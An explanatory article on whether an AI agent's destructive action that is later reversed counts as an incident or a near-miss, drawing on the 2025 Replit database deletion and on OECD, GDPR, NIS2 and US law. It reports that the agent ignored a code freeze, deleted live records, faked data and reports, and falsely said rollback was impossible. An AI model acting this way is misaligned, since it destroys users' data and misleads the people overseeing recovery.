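# Whether destructive AI agent actions undone by backups or rollback count as incidents or near-misses

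## What it means for an AI agent's destructive action to be undone

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software, often without a person approving each step. It may take destructive actions, such as deleting records, overwriting a working configuration or sending money to the wrong account. People can often reverse the damage by restoring a copy or getting the recipient to return the money. A *recovered action* is a destructive action by an AI agent that took effect and that someone later reversed, at least in part. Organisations that record AI failures usually distinguish incidents, in which harm happened, from near-misses, in which harm could have happened but did not. A recovered action partly resembles both, so these organisations have to decide how to classify it.

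### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A widely reported example involves Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software for its customers. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, set out to build a working app with the agent in 30 days and began posting about it on 11 July 2025, according to Gil in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Lemkin was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the code to the model. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts. By the fourth day, Gil writes, the agent had invented people and started to overwrite the company's actual database with fake entries. On 17 July, the eighth day in the timeline of TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent was masking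 bugs with fake data and reports.

Lemkin had by then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which Replit's platform had no way to enforce, and the agent kept making changes.

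On 17 or 18 July (accounts differ), the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes from Lemkin's screenshots. In projects of this kind, such a command usually changes the database's structure to match the code, and it can delete existing tables in the process. Replit at the time used a single database for previewing, testing and production (the live version a business relies on), so the command wiped 1,206 live executive records and at least 1,196 company records. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent for an explanation.

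The agent's replies called the command "a catastrophic error in judgment" and said it ran the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. The record counts also come from the agent's admission, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, although SaaStr later repeated them in its own name.

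When asked about recovery, the agent said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. That was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 19 July, which said "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, had offered Lemkin help on 18 July, and on 20 July he publicly called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised a refund and a postmortem, and explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, gave the agent access to the documentation on rollback, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin kept using the product, and SaaStr welcomed most of these changes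 but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### Where the accounts conflict

Published accounts disagree on how much of the data was real. According to heise online, Lemkin played the matter down somewhat, saying that the deleted data was real but the app was a demo. The Stack, a technology news site, was more dismissive, calling "production" a "rather grand term" for a quickly made pet project. But SaaStr wrote of "live business data", and in its *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding* Lemkin described the goal as a "commercial grade app". These descriptions are mostly compatible, since an unfinished app can hold real contact details. The 4,000 fictional people who appear in many retellings belong to a separate error and don't count towards the deleted records. But if Gil is right about the fake entries of the fourth day, some of the deleted records may already have been false,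 and none of these accounts distinguishes them from the real ones.

Sources also disagree on who restored the data and how. Lemkin's post credits the rollback function. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", and heise online reported that a backup existed and could be imported. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a Fast Company report that Replit recovered the data for Lemkin. Athrappully wrote on 23 July that Lemkin had no way to roll back, four days after Lemkin had said otherwise. Lemkin's own post deserves the most weight because it is first-hand and was written that day. The Stack quotes Masad's public statement that Replit has backups and offers "a one-click restore", but this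 describes a product feature and doesn't establish who used it. On Replit's system, a rollback and a restore from a stored copy could also be the same operation, because of the mechanism described below.

heise online mentions around 100 hours of lost working time, but this is probably the time spent building the app, since SaaStr gives nearly the same figure for all the work done *before* the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* refers to "significant data loss". Neither names a record that stayed missing, and SaaStr calls the recovery successful. The data was most likely restored in full or nearly so, but none of these accounts says when the copy Lemkin went back to was made, so it is unclear how much recent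 work it lacked.

### Attempt, effect and restoration

Three moments matter in any such event. The *attempt* is when the agent issues the command or request. The action *takes effect* when the world outside the agent changes, for example when the database commits the deletion, the running system loads the new settings, or the money leaves the account. *Restoration* is when people can again use what they had before, or something close to it. In the Replit case, the attempt and the effect were probably seconds apart, and restoration came a day or two later.

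A safeguard can stop an action after it is attempted but before it takes effect. For example, a permission system refuses the command, a person declines to approve it, or a bank rejects the transfer. No records go missing, no batch job fails, and the only trace is a line in a log. Replit's separation of databases is a safeguard of this kind. It confines the agent to the development database by default, so the same command would have emptied a test copy and left the live contacts intact.

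Even when a destructive action is later undone, the records are gone for some period, and whatever depends on them fails or waits. Someone has to notice the loss, find out what can be recovered and restore it. In the July 2025 case, Lemkin also wrongly believed that no version of the data still existed, because the agent had told him so. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent's claim delayed recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged it.

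The point at which an action takes effect depends on the kind of action. If an agent schedules a payment for Friday and a clerk cancels it on Thursday, the payment never took effect. A faulty settings file saved by an agent also has no effect if an engineer corrects it before any running system reads it. A deletion can take effect in part. If an engineer interrupts a long deletion halfway, the second half was blocked, and the first half is a recovered action if the missing rows are restored. Engineers also use "rollback" for cancelling a group of changes that the database has not yet committed, which happens before the changes take effect. In what follows, *rollback* means returning a system to an earlier recorded state after the change was already live.

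### Restoring a database

A *backup* is a separate copy of data from which someone can restore a lost original. The simplest kind is a snapshot, which holds the data as it stood at one instant, so restoring it does not recover later changes. Point-in-time restore is more precise because the database system also keeps a continuous history of changes, which lets an operator restore the data to any chosen moment, such as one minute before a deletion.

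Replit's recovery in July 2025 combined a backup with a rollback. Two months before the deletion, Soto (2025) described the design in *Replit App History* on behalf of Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Each time the agent reached a milestone, Replit recorded a checkpoint covering both code and data. Neon tracked every change to the data and typically kept up to seven days of that history. When a user chose a checkpoint, Replit had Neon create a "branch" of the database at that exact timestamp. Creating a branch is fast because it starts out sharing the original's stored data, and the system writes new data only where the two come to differ. If the user decided to go back for good, Replit replaced the current database with the branch. One click therefore retrieved an older copy and rolled the app back to it, which would explain why some reporters wrote of a backup and others of a rollback.

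A restore cannot bring back data created after the copy was made. Suppose a shop takes 40 orders an hour and makes a snapshot at 9:00. An agent deletes the order database at 11:30, and staff restore the snapshot at 14:00. No copy contains the 100 orders placed between 9:00 and 11:30. This data, created between the last usable copy and the destructive action, is the *recovery gap*. If the shop kept taking orders into the emptied database until 14:00, the rollback also discards those 100 orders unless someone exports them first. A point-in-time restore to 11:29 would shrink the recovery gap to about one order, but it would not preserve the orders taken after the deletion.

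Replit has warned users about this second kind of loss. Its quick-start guide at the time, which The Stack quotes, described rollback as "discarding all changes made after that point", including database changes. Replit's current guide, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, contains a similar warning, but also says that a user who has gone back too far can roll forward to a later checkpoint. Rolling forward cannot restore work that no checkpoint captured.

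The word "usable" in the definition of the recovery gap matters because a copy preserves whatever was wrong when the system made it. If fake entries had been displacing real ones in Lemkin's database since the fourth day, a checkpoint from the eighth day would contain the fakes. A clean copy would have to come from further back, which would lengthen the gap. The history is also limited. With seven days of it, a restore on 19 July could reach back to 12 July, one day before the trouble that Gil reports. A user who accepted the agent's statement that recovery was impossible and gave up for a week or so might have found that recovery was no longer possible.

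Restoring a database on Replit now takes more steps. A rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and a user must select an option to include the development database. Production data needs a separate point-in-time restore. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for these restores on the Core plan, which Lemkin was paying for in 2025.

### Reverting a configuration

Configuration means the settings that control how a system behaves, such as who may log in, which server receives the traffic, and how many messages go out per hour. Teams usually keep earlier versions, so an engineer can restore one and reload the system within minutes. The settings themselves seldom have a significant recovery gap, because people change them rarely and record each change.

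Restoring the correct settings does not reverse what a system did under the wrong ones. If an agent makes a private folder public for an hour, restoring the access rule closes the folder, but anyone who downloaded the files still has them. If an agent points a mailing program at the wrong list, the messages stay in recipients' inboxes after the correct list is restored. In a small example from Lemkin's project, Lemkin asked the agent for an apology letter, and the agent wrote one and sent it to Replit's staff. Athrappully relays Lemkin's complaint that the letter was "full of half truths", but restoring a checkpoint could not have recalled it. Replit's guide advises users to consider the effect on external integrations (outside services connected to an app) before they roll back.

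Reverting one part of a system can also break another. Neon warns that because agents often change an app's code and database together, reverting only the code may cause broken queries and mismatched data. The operator must then either leave the two mismatched or roll back the database as well, losing any legitimate work people have entered since the restore point.

### Offsetting a payment

The usual remedy for a completed payment is a *compensating transaction*, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. It doesn't return the ledger to an earlier state, because both entries stay on the record and sum to zero.

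Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $5,000 invoice twice, and the supplier returns the second payment three days later. The refund corrects the balance, apart from any transfer fees, but the account was $5,000 short for those three days. If a rent payment bounced during that time, the refund does not reverse that. Unlike restoring a file, compensation also depends on the other party. A supplier the company deals with every month will probably return the money, but a stranger who received it by mistake may have spent it, and a fraudster will have disappeared with it.

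Whatever kind of destructive action an agent takes, the hardest things to reverse are the decisions people made because of it. If a manager sees an emptied sales table and cancels a delivery, restoring the table doesn't reinstate the delivery. Reinstating it may be easy, or the truck may have gone elsewhere. Somebody has to find the decisions people made on the wrong data and revisit them one at a time, often without a record of what they were.

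### The question of classification

The most widely used terms come from the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. In brief:

- An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm of a listed kind.
- An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the OECD places it among the hazards.

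A blocked command easily fits the last two descriptions, and an irreversible deletion fits the first if the loss is of a listed kind. Lemkin's contacts were gone on 18 July and back on 19 July. If harm depends on how people are finally left, the restoration turned a harmful event into a harmless one, with some trouble along the way. If harm can be complete on the day the records vanish, the restoration made the event less bad but did not change what kind of event it was.

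## What the OECD definitions say about harm that is later repaired

The OECD developed its terms in three papers, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. None contains a rule for harm that is later repaired, so the answer has to come from the wording of the definitions, their notes, and what the drafters dropped while developing them.

### The near-miss tier of 2023

The first paper, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), compares how aviation, nuclear power, medicine, information security and other fields define an incident. It also includes the working definitions that experts had discussed in OECD workshops.

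The experts wanted a way to record events in which an AI system nearly caused harm, and proposed several tiers. An AI incident was an event that caused harm. A near-miss was an event that almost caused harm, but people escaped it "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". A hazard was a situation in which harm was possible but had not yet occurred. In the paper's example, self-driving cars on sale with known defects are a hazard. If one of them fails to stop at an intersection, the event is a near-miss if nobody identifies any harm and can be an incident if somebody does.

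The condition about safety measures matters for recovered actions because a backup is usually a safety measure. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database and staff restore it from the nightly backup before anyone needs it, so the company comes to no harm. Under the 2023 wording this would not be a near-miss, because the company had prepared for such a loss. If the data survived only because an engineer happened to have copied it to a laptop that morning, the event would be a near-miss, because the company avoided harm by luck. The wording also applied only where no harm had occurred, so it did not address harm that was later repaired.

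By the time the paper came out, the experts had agreed to drop the separate tier for near-misses and treat them as hazards, because they found it hard to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing an incident. That reason doesn't address the safety-measures condition, which was dropped along with the tier, and Perset and colleagues report no discussion of it.

The survey also shows that the OECD had models for dealing with temporary harm. The EU's medical device regulation treats a "temporary or permanent serious deterioration" of a patient's health as a serious incident, even if the patient fully recovers. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a cybersecurity incident as an event with an impact on the organisation "prompting the need for response and recovery". Under that definition, the need to restore a system is part of what makes an event an incident. Similar wording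 for AI would have settled whether most harmful actions that are later undone count as incidents, but the OECD did not adopt any.

### Actual and plausible harm in the 2024 paper

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the definitions that the OECD uses today. Under these definitions, an AI incident has to lead, "directly or indirectly", to harm under one of four headings:

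- harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard uses the same four headings.

An agent's mistaken deletion is clearly a use or malfunction of an AI system, so the classification depends on the harm. For ordinary business data, the relevant heading is harm to property. Lawyers can argue about whether a database is property, but this matters less because the notes to the definition place financial harm, and reputational harm to organisations, under the same heading. A company that loses money because its data is missing has therefore suffered a listed harm whether or not the data is property, and the definition sets no minimum amount.

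The notes describe near-misses as events that "could have led to an AI incident". Unlike the 2023 draft, this wording has no condition about safety measures, so a deletion that a planned backup made harmless can now count as a near-miss. An event is a near-miss only if no incident followed, so anyone applying the definitions has to decide first whether a listed harm occurred.

Unlike the OECD definitions, the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near-misses as incidents. The paper notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Under its definition, every deletion that is later reversed is an incident if it caused harm or could have, though it may still be disputed whether it was a harm event or a near-miss.

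### Reversible harm in the 2024 paper

The word "irreversible" appears in the OECD definitions only in connection with critical infrastructure. Any disruption of critical infrastructure can make an event an AI incident, but the disruption must be "serious and irreversible" to make it a *serious* AI incident. Serious harm to property is enough for a serious AI incident, whether or not anyone can undo it.

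The irreversibility condition for critical infrastructure is the best evidence in the text about repair. Serious incidents are a subset of incidents. If an outage at a power company must be irreversible to count as serious, a reversible outage must still be an ordinary incident, because otherwise the condition would exclude nothing. So repair can lower the grade of an event affecting critical infrastructure, but it does not turn the event into a near-miss. It would be strange if repair had a stronger effect for property, where the definitions don't mention reversibility.

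Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious incident with the draft EU AI Act, which required disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible but did not require this of harm to property. The difference may therefore come from EU negotiators thinking about power cuts rather than OECD experts thinking about deleted data. This weakens any claim about what the OECD intended, but a reversible outage at a power company still fits the definition of an ordinary incident.

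An annex to the 2024 paper supports the same reading. It includes a table from the 2023 survey of eleven "dimensions of harm", drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws. One dimension, materialisation, separates potential from actual harm, and another, reversibility, separates reversible from irreversible harm. Because these are separate dimensions, a harm can be both actual and reversible. If repair turned actual harm back into potential harm, there would be little reason to record the two dimensions separately.

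The annex is only illustrative, though, and its one-line entry on reversibility has no guidance on how quickly or fully someone must be able to undo a harm. It also doesn't distinguish reversible harm from harm that someone has actually reversed. If Lemkin had given up on the contacts after the agent's false answer, the harm would have been permanent even though he could have reversed it.

Perset and Aranda wrote in their conclusion that the OECD's upcoming reporting framework would address reversibility, along with severity, scope, recurrence and several other dimensions.

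### The 2025 reporting framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) specified what an AI incident report should contain. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and the OECD's incident monitor. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that they considered essential for other reasons. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory.

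Reversibility is not among the framework's 29 criteria, and Perset and colleagues do not explain why. Tangibility, recurrence and timeframe also lack their own fields. The selection method is a likely cause, because a feature of harm that few existing databases record will seldom appear in three sources out of four. But the drafters could have included reversibility among the 19 extra criteria, as they did with the quantification of harm. According to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post about the framework, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also shaped the final list, so somebody may have considered reversibility and rejected it.

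Four of the remaining fields are the most relevant to a recovered action:

| Field | Mandatory? | Relevant options | What it can record about a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster, other | Only the submitter's overall judgement |
| Harm type | Yes | Economic/property, reputational, critical infrastructure | Nothing |
| Quantification of harm | No | Economic losses, number of affected stakeholders, compensation | The cost of downtime and repair, if the submitter counts it |
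| Actions taken | No | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation | The restoration, as "remediation" |

The form has a field for the date when the event first occurred but none for when it ended, so submitters can give the length of the downtime only in open text. The field for actions taken is optional, and the framework describes it as being for submitters from the organisation that developed or deployed the system. If customers are also meant to use this field, those who restored the data on their own may not realise it.

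The form lists compensation under the quantification of harm. If Replit's customer had filed a report, the refund Masad promised would have been recorded as a measure of the harm, not deducted from it. This placement fits the view that remedying a harm does not erase it, though the layout of a form is weak evidence.

The severity field also accepts more than one answer, whereas the field on how widely the system was deployed accepts only one. A submitter could therefore tick both "incident" and "hazard" for the same deletion, to show that some harm occurred and that worse could have followed. Perset and colleagues give no instructions for doing so, and it is unclear whether they meant to allow this.

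National authorities can adapt the form, and a field for reversibility would not be hard to design. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and made irreversibility a separate criterion. They assess it in four layers: containing the event, restoring control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. Restoring a database would address the technical layer. A delivery that a manager cancelled because the sales table was empty would presumably belong to the societal layer. The criterion applies only to permanent damage with cross-border effects, so few recovered deletions would meet it, but a reporting form could use the same layers without that restriction.

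### The definitions in 2026

The OECD's May 2024 definitions are the ones to apply, because the OECD does not appear to have revised them in 2026. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still gave the same wording on 2 December. It also described public submissions based on the 2025 framework as under development, so language models that sort news reports still assign the monitor's labels. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes and studies media coverage rather than terminology.

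### A deletion that nobody notices

Suppose an agent deletes a furniture shop's order database, and the shop restores it from a backup. Under the OECD definitions, the event is an incident if the deletion led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms, in which case the remaining question is whether the harm was serious. If the deletion led to no such harm but plausibly could have, the event is a hazard, and more specifically a near-miss.

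In the mildest version, the agent deletes the database at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and an automatic check restores a complete copy ten minutes later. In those ten minutes, no customer visits the website and no other program reads the database. Nobody has to work on the repair.

On the most natural reading, no listed harm occurred, because the shop already held an identical copy of its data, and a copy of data is as good as the original. One could object that the deletion still harmed the shop's property for ten minutes, just as a vandal harms a shop window even if the owner replaces it before opening time. But a new window costs money, and the shop had no financial loss. The event therefore fits the 2024 description of a near-miss. It would have failed the 2023 test, because an automatic restore is a safety measure rather than a matter of circumstance.

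An event that causes harm is an incident even if no one notices the harm. For example, a scheduling program might read the empty database at 3:05 and drop six deliveries from Monday's list. The shop later refunds two angry customers and never connects the refunds with the agent. The words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to cover this loss, even though it came through another program, so the event was an incident. Someone who knew only about the deletion and the quick restore would report a near-miss. The 2023 draft included among its hazards systems that people reasonably suspected "of having already caused unidentified incidents", but the 2024 notes have no equivalent.

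The word "plausibly" is also hard to apply when a safeguard is reliable. Deleting an order database can cost a shop money, but if the automatic restore works every time, it is less clear that this particular deletion could have. Perset and Aranda give no rule on whether to judge plausibility with the safeguard in place or as if it were absent. If it is judged with the safeguard in place, a very reliable backup could take the event out of the hazard category, and the OECD would have no term for it.

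### A day of downtime

Now suppose the agent deletes the database at 9:00 on Monday, and the shop recovers every order by 9:00 on Tuesday. The shop can't take new orders in the meantime, so several customers buy their sofas elsewhere, which costs it $2,000 in profit. A contractor charges another $1,500 for the restoration.

These are financial harms, so the event is an incident. The complete recovery on Tuesday does not bring back the $3,500, and the definition contains no exception for harm that is later repaired. It is probably not a serious incident, but Perset and Aranda leave that judgement to each jurisdiction.

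One of the OECD blog post's examples supports this reading. A faulty facial recognition match linked a man to a theft in a state where he did not live, and he spent ten days in jail before investigators cleared him. The post presents the case as an AI mistake with serious consequences. Clearing the man corrected the error but did not restore those ten days or the thousands of dollars he lost. The post does not represent the OECD's official views, and losing one's liberty is much worse than losing a day's trade. Still, it would be hard to explain why a later correction would erase the shop's harm but not the man's.

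The OECD text is much harder to apply when nobody clearly loses money. Suppose all the customers return on Tuesday and place the same orders, and the shop's own technician restores the database during normal working hours. The shop's business was disrupted for a day, but its accounts look the same as they would have otherwise.

The definition names disruption as a harm only for critical infrastructure. If the database had belonged to a hospital or a water company, a day's disruption could be enough even without financial loss. One can infer that ordinary downtime was left out deliberately. One can also argue that the technician's day was a financial harm, because it cost the shop money it would not otherwise have spent. The first inference puts a little too much weight on the exact wording, since the paper describes its definitions as preliminary and aims to avoid being "overly prescriptive".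 The second would make nearly every recovered action an incident, since somebody nearly always spends time on the recovery. Neither reading is clearly wrong. A Georgetown University severity scale reproduced in the 2023 survey has a bottom level for minor expense that is "easily remedied", but the OECD did not include such a level in its own definitions.

The published accounts of the Replit deletion don't establish what the downtime and recovery cost, so it is unclear which of these two versions of the shop's day it more closely resembles.

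### Data that never returns

In the last version, the shop restores its database from Sunday night's snapshot and finds that 60 orders from Monday morning are missing and staff can't reconstruct them. Some customers call to complain. Others never get their furniture and ask their banks to reverse the payment.

This case is the easiest to classify. The event is an incident even though the shop recovered thousands of other orders, because the definition requires only that the event led to harm.

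However, permanent loss is not always harm. If the 60 missing entries were test data, or fictional people like the ones Replit's agent invented, the shop might be no worse off without them. The OECD's headings cover harm to people, infrastructure, rights and property, and being irreversible does not by itself put a deletion under any of them.

An incident is not serious just because the harm is permanent. If the 60 orders were worth $9,000, most authorities would probably regard their loss as an ordinary incident, even though it is irreversible. An outage that cost a large retailer $50 million could well be a serious incident even if the retailer recovered every record, because serious harm to property need not be irreversible. If a water company had the same outage, it would not be serious under the infrastructure heading once service had returned, but the financial loss might still make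 it serious under the property heading.

On the 2025 form, a shop that recovered all its data after a costly day and a shop that permanently lost 60 orders could give identical answers in all four fields above. Both would report an incident, economic harm, a sum of money and remediation. Only the written descriptions could show which shop got its data back, and only if the submitters mentioned it.

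## The case for calling it an incident

The argument for calling a destructive action an incident even after it is undone is that harm occurs when people lose something they relied on, and undoing the damage limits that harm but doesn't erase it. People already talk about injuries this way. A collision that breaks a cyclist's arm still counts as an accident, not a near-miss, after the arm heals.

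The furniture shop shows why the argument is plausible for data. On Monday afternoon, with its order database gone, a shop that will recover everything on Tuesday is in the same position as a shop that will never recover anything. Neither can look up an order, and customers of both see an error page. If the second shop is already harmed on Monday, it is hard to deny that the first is too. The comparison shows only that both shops are harmed by being without their data, which may be a small harm next to permanent loss. That is enough for defenders of this position, who can accept that a good backup makes an incident much less severe and still count it as an incident.

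Repair also presupposes that something broke. If an engineer has to spend an evening restoring a database, that work is evidence of damage. There would have been nothing to restore if a permission system had refused the agent's command. Lawmakers and engineers dealt with temporary data loss long before AI agents existed, and most of their rules follow this reasoning.

### Temporary loss in data protection law

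The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition does not state how long a loss must last.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) describe an availability breach as an "accidental or unauthorised loss of access to, or destruction of, personal data". Permanent loss is always a breach. A security incident that makes data unavailable "for a period of time" is also a breach, because lack of access can seriously affect people, but planned maintenance is not.

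The EDPB bases this on the GDPR's security rules, under which controllers should be able to restore access to data in a timely manner after an incident. A working backup is therefore part of the security they should already have. A controller that restores data from one was prepared, but may still have had a breach.

A breach can happen without an attacker. The EDPB's examples include data that someone deleted by accident, and a footnote extends the idea of a security incident to an organisation's own internal processing. So an AI agent that mistakenly wipes a customer table would normally cause a breach, even if staff restore the table the same day. Lemkin's contact records presumably named individual executives, which would make them personal data wherever the GDPR applied.

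An event can be a breach even if the controller doesn't have to report it. Under the regulation, a controller must document every breach, including "its effects and the remedial action taken", so the record can include breaches that have been repaired. The controller must also notify the national authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

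The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) apply these duties to fictitious cases based on the authorities' experience. In the first, ransomware attackers encrypt the files of a small manufacturing company that holds data on a few dozen clients and employees. The company had already encrypted that data itself, so the attackers can't read it, and the logs show that they copied nothing out. Staff restore everything from a backup within a few hours, without delaying anyone's pay or any client request. The EDPB still treats the attack as a breach that the company must document, but the company doesn't have to notify anyone.

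Two further cases vary the recovery and its consequences:

| Organisation | Recovery | Effect on people | Document? | Notify the authority? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small manufacturer | Electronic backup, a few hours | No significant effect | Yes | No | No |
| Agricultural company | Mostly from paper records, five working days | Minor delivery delays | Yes | Yes | No |
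| Hospital | Electronic backup, two working days | Surgery cancelled or postponed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The duty to document is the same in all three cases, however good the recovery was. The hospital had an electronic backup and recovered faster than the agricultural company, but it has the heaviest duties because of what happened to patients during those two days. This fits the case for calling reversed actions incidents, since the EDPB judges the hospital by the effects of the disruption and not by the state of its files afterwards.

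The manufacturer's case is an imperfect parallel for a deletion by an agent, because the EDPB classifies the attack as unlawful alteration and unauthorised access. It might therefore have been a breach even if temporary unavailability didn't count. The 2023 guidelines give a closer example, in which a power cut of several minutes leaves customers unable to phone a call centre and access their records. There is no intruder and nothing is lost. The EDPB says the controller need not notify anyone, but calls the power cut "still a recordable incident".

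A more serious problem with relying on the GDPR is that a breach is not the same as a harm. The EDPB decides whether a breach occurred before it assesses the risk to people. In the manufacturer's case, it found only minor consequences for clients and employees. The OECD definition of an AI incident, by contrast, requires actual harm. So the guidance is good evidence that a later repair doesn't change the fact that an event occurred, but weaker evidence that every such event harmed someone.

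### The NIS2 definitions and a recovered deletion

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as cloud computing and public administration. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that people reach through computer systems. It defines a near miss as an event that could have done so, "but that was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise".

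Suppose an agent at a cloud provider deletes a table of customer accounts at 10:00, and staff restore it at noon. The data was unavailable for two hours, so the event was an incident. It would have been a near miss only if the data had never become unavailable, for example because a permission system refused the agent's command.

The directive's definition of incident handling supports this reading because it includes actions to "respond to and recover from an incident". If recovery turned incidents into near misses, every successfully handled incident would stop counting as an incident.

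Not every deletion is an incident under these definitions. Many services keep a second live copy of their data that takes over within moments if the first fails. If the agent deletes one copy and customers keep using the other without interruption, the data has arguably stayed available, and "near miss" is the better description. A nightly backup is different because nobody can use its data until someone restores it.

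The shop's deletion at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is harder to classify. An automatic check restored the database after ten minutes, before anyone had tried to use it. An international standard that the EDPB cites defines availability as being "accessible and usable upon demand". That definition covers what would happen if someone asked for the data, and any request during those ten minutes would have failed. The deletion was therefore probably an incident under NIS2, which requires only that something compromised the data. It was still a near-miss on the most natural reading of the OECD's definitions, because the OECD requires harm for an incident.

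Under NIS2, as under the GDPR, an event can be an incident without having to be reported. An organisation must report an incident only if it is significant, meaning that it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Because this includes harm that could have happened, the organisation can't assume that a quick restore removes the duty to report. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. It may report lesser incidents and near misses voluntarily.

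These definitions come from the directive as adopted in 2022. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in its draft Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025), an annotated copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks these amendments in the text.

### The cost of restoring data in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, covers people who knowingly or intentionally misuse computers, so an agent's mistake would rarely fall under it. But the Act's definitions of how a deletion harms its victim are useful even when no crime has been committed.

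Section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines "damage" as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", or of a program, system or information, with no minimum duration. It defines "loss" as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including what the victim spends on returning the affected data or system to its earlier state, and revenue lost because of an interruption of service. A victim who restores every record has therefore still suffered a loss, which includes the cost of the restoration.

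In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit counted salaried employees' repair work toward the loss from a computer intrusion. Nicholas Middleton, a former computer administrator at the internet provider Slip.net, had broken into its systems and deleted its billing system and two internal databases. The company's president and its system administrator spent a weekend repairing the damage, with help from other employees. At that time, an impairment counted as damage only if it caused a loss of at least $5,000 or met another condition, such as physical injury. Middleton argued that the president drew a fixed salary, so the president's repair work cost the company nothing extra. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction. It saw no reason to think Congress wanted the result to depend on whether salaried employees, hourly employees or contractors did the repair.

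The OECD text does not settle whether the furniture shop suffered financial harm when its own technician restored the database during normal working hours. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the shop did, though valuing the technician's time is a separate problem.

The case law is mixed. In *Cheney v. IPD Analytics*, a federal case in the Southern District of Florida, an employee had deleted files from a company laptop, and the parties disputed whether the company's server still held copies. Magistrate Judge Edwin Torres wrote in a 2009 recommendation that deletion alone is not "damage" if the data is still available to the victim by other means. He recommended leaving the dispute to a trial because a company representative had testified that only some of the files were on the server.

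*Cheney* is the best authority among these cases for giving weight to copies, but colleagues there could have opened a file on the server immediately. Torres took "availability" to mean that data is readily obtainable, and a database that takes a day to restore isn't readily obtainable during that day. *Cheney* therefore supports an exception for duplicates that people can use at once, like the second live copy above, much more than it supports one for backups that someone has to restore.

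Another court seems to have been more generous to victims. According to the law firm Miller Canfield, it held that a company met the Act's damage requirement by alleging that it had to take remedial measures to restore a computer. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the company did not yet have to prove that allegation.

### Rollback as a trigger for a postmortem

Software engineers have their own practice for deciding which failures deserve a written review. Google calls the work of keeping its services running site reliability engineering. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on the subject, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, covering its impact, its causes, what engineers did about it and how to prevent another. The chapter lists five common triggers:

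- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond a certain threshold;
- "data loss of any kind";
- intervention by the on-call engineer;
- a resolution time above some threshold;
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem.

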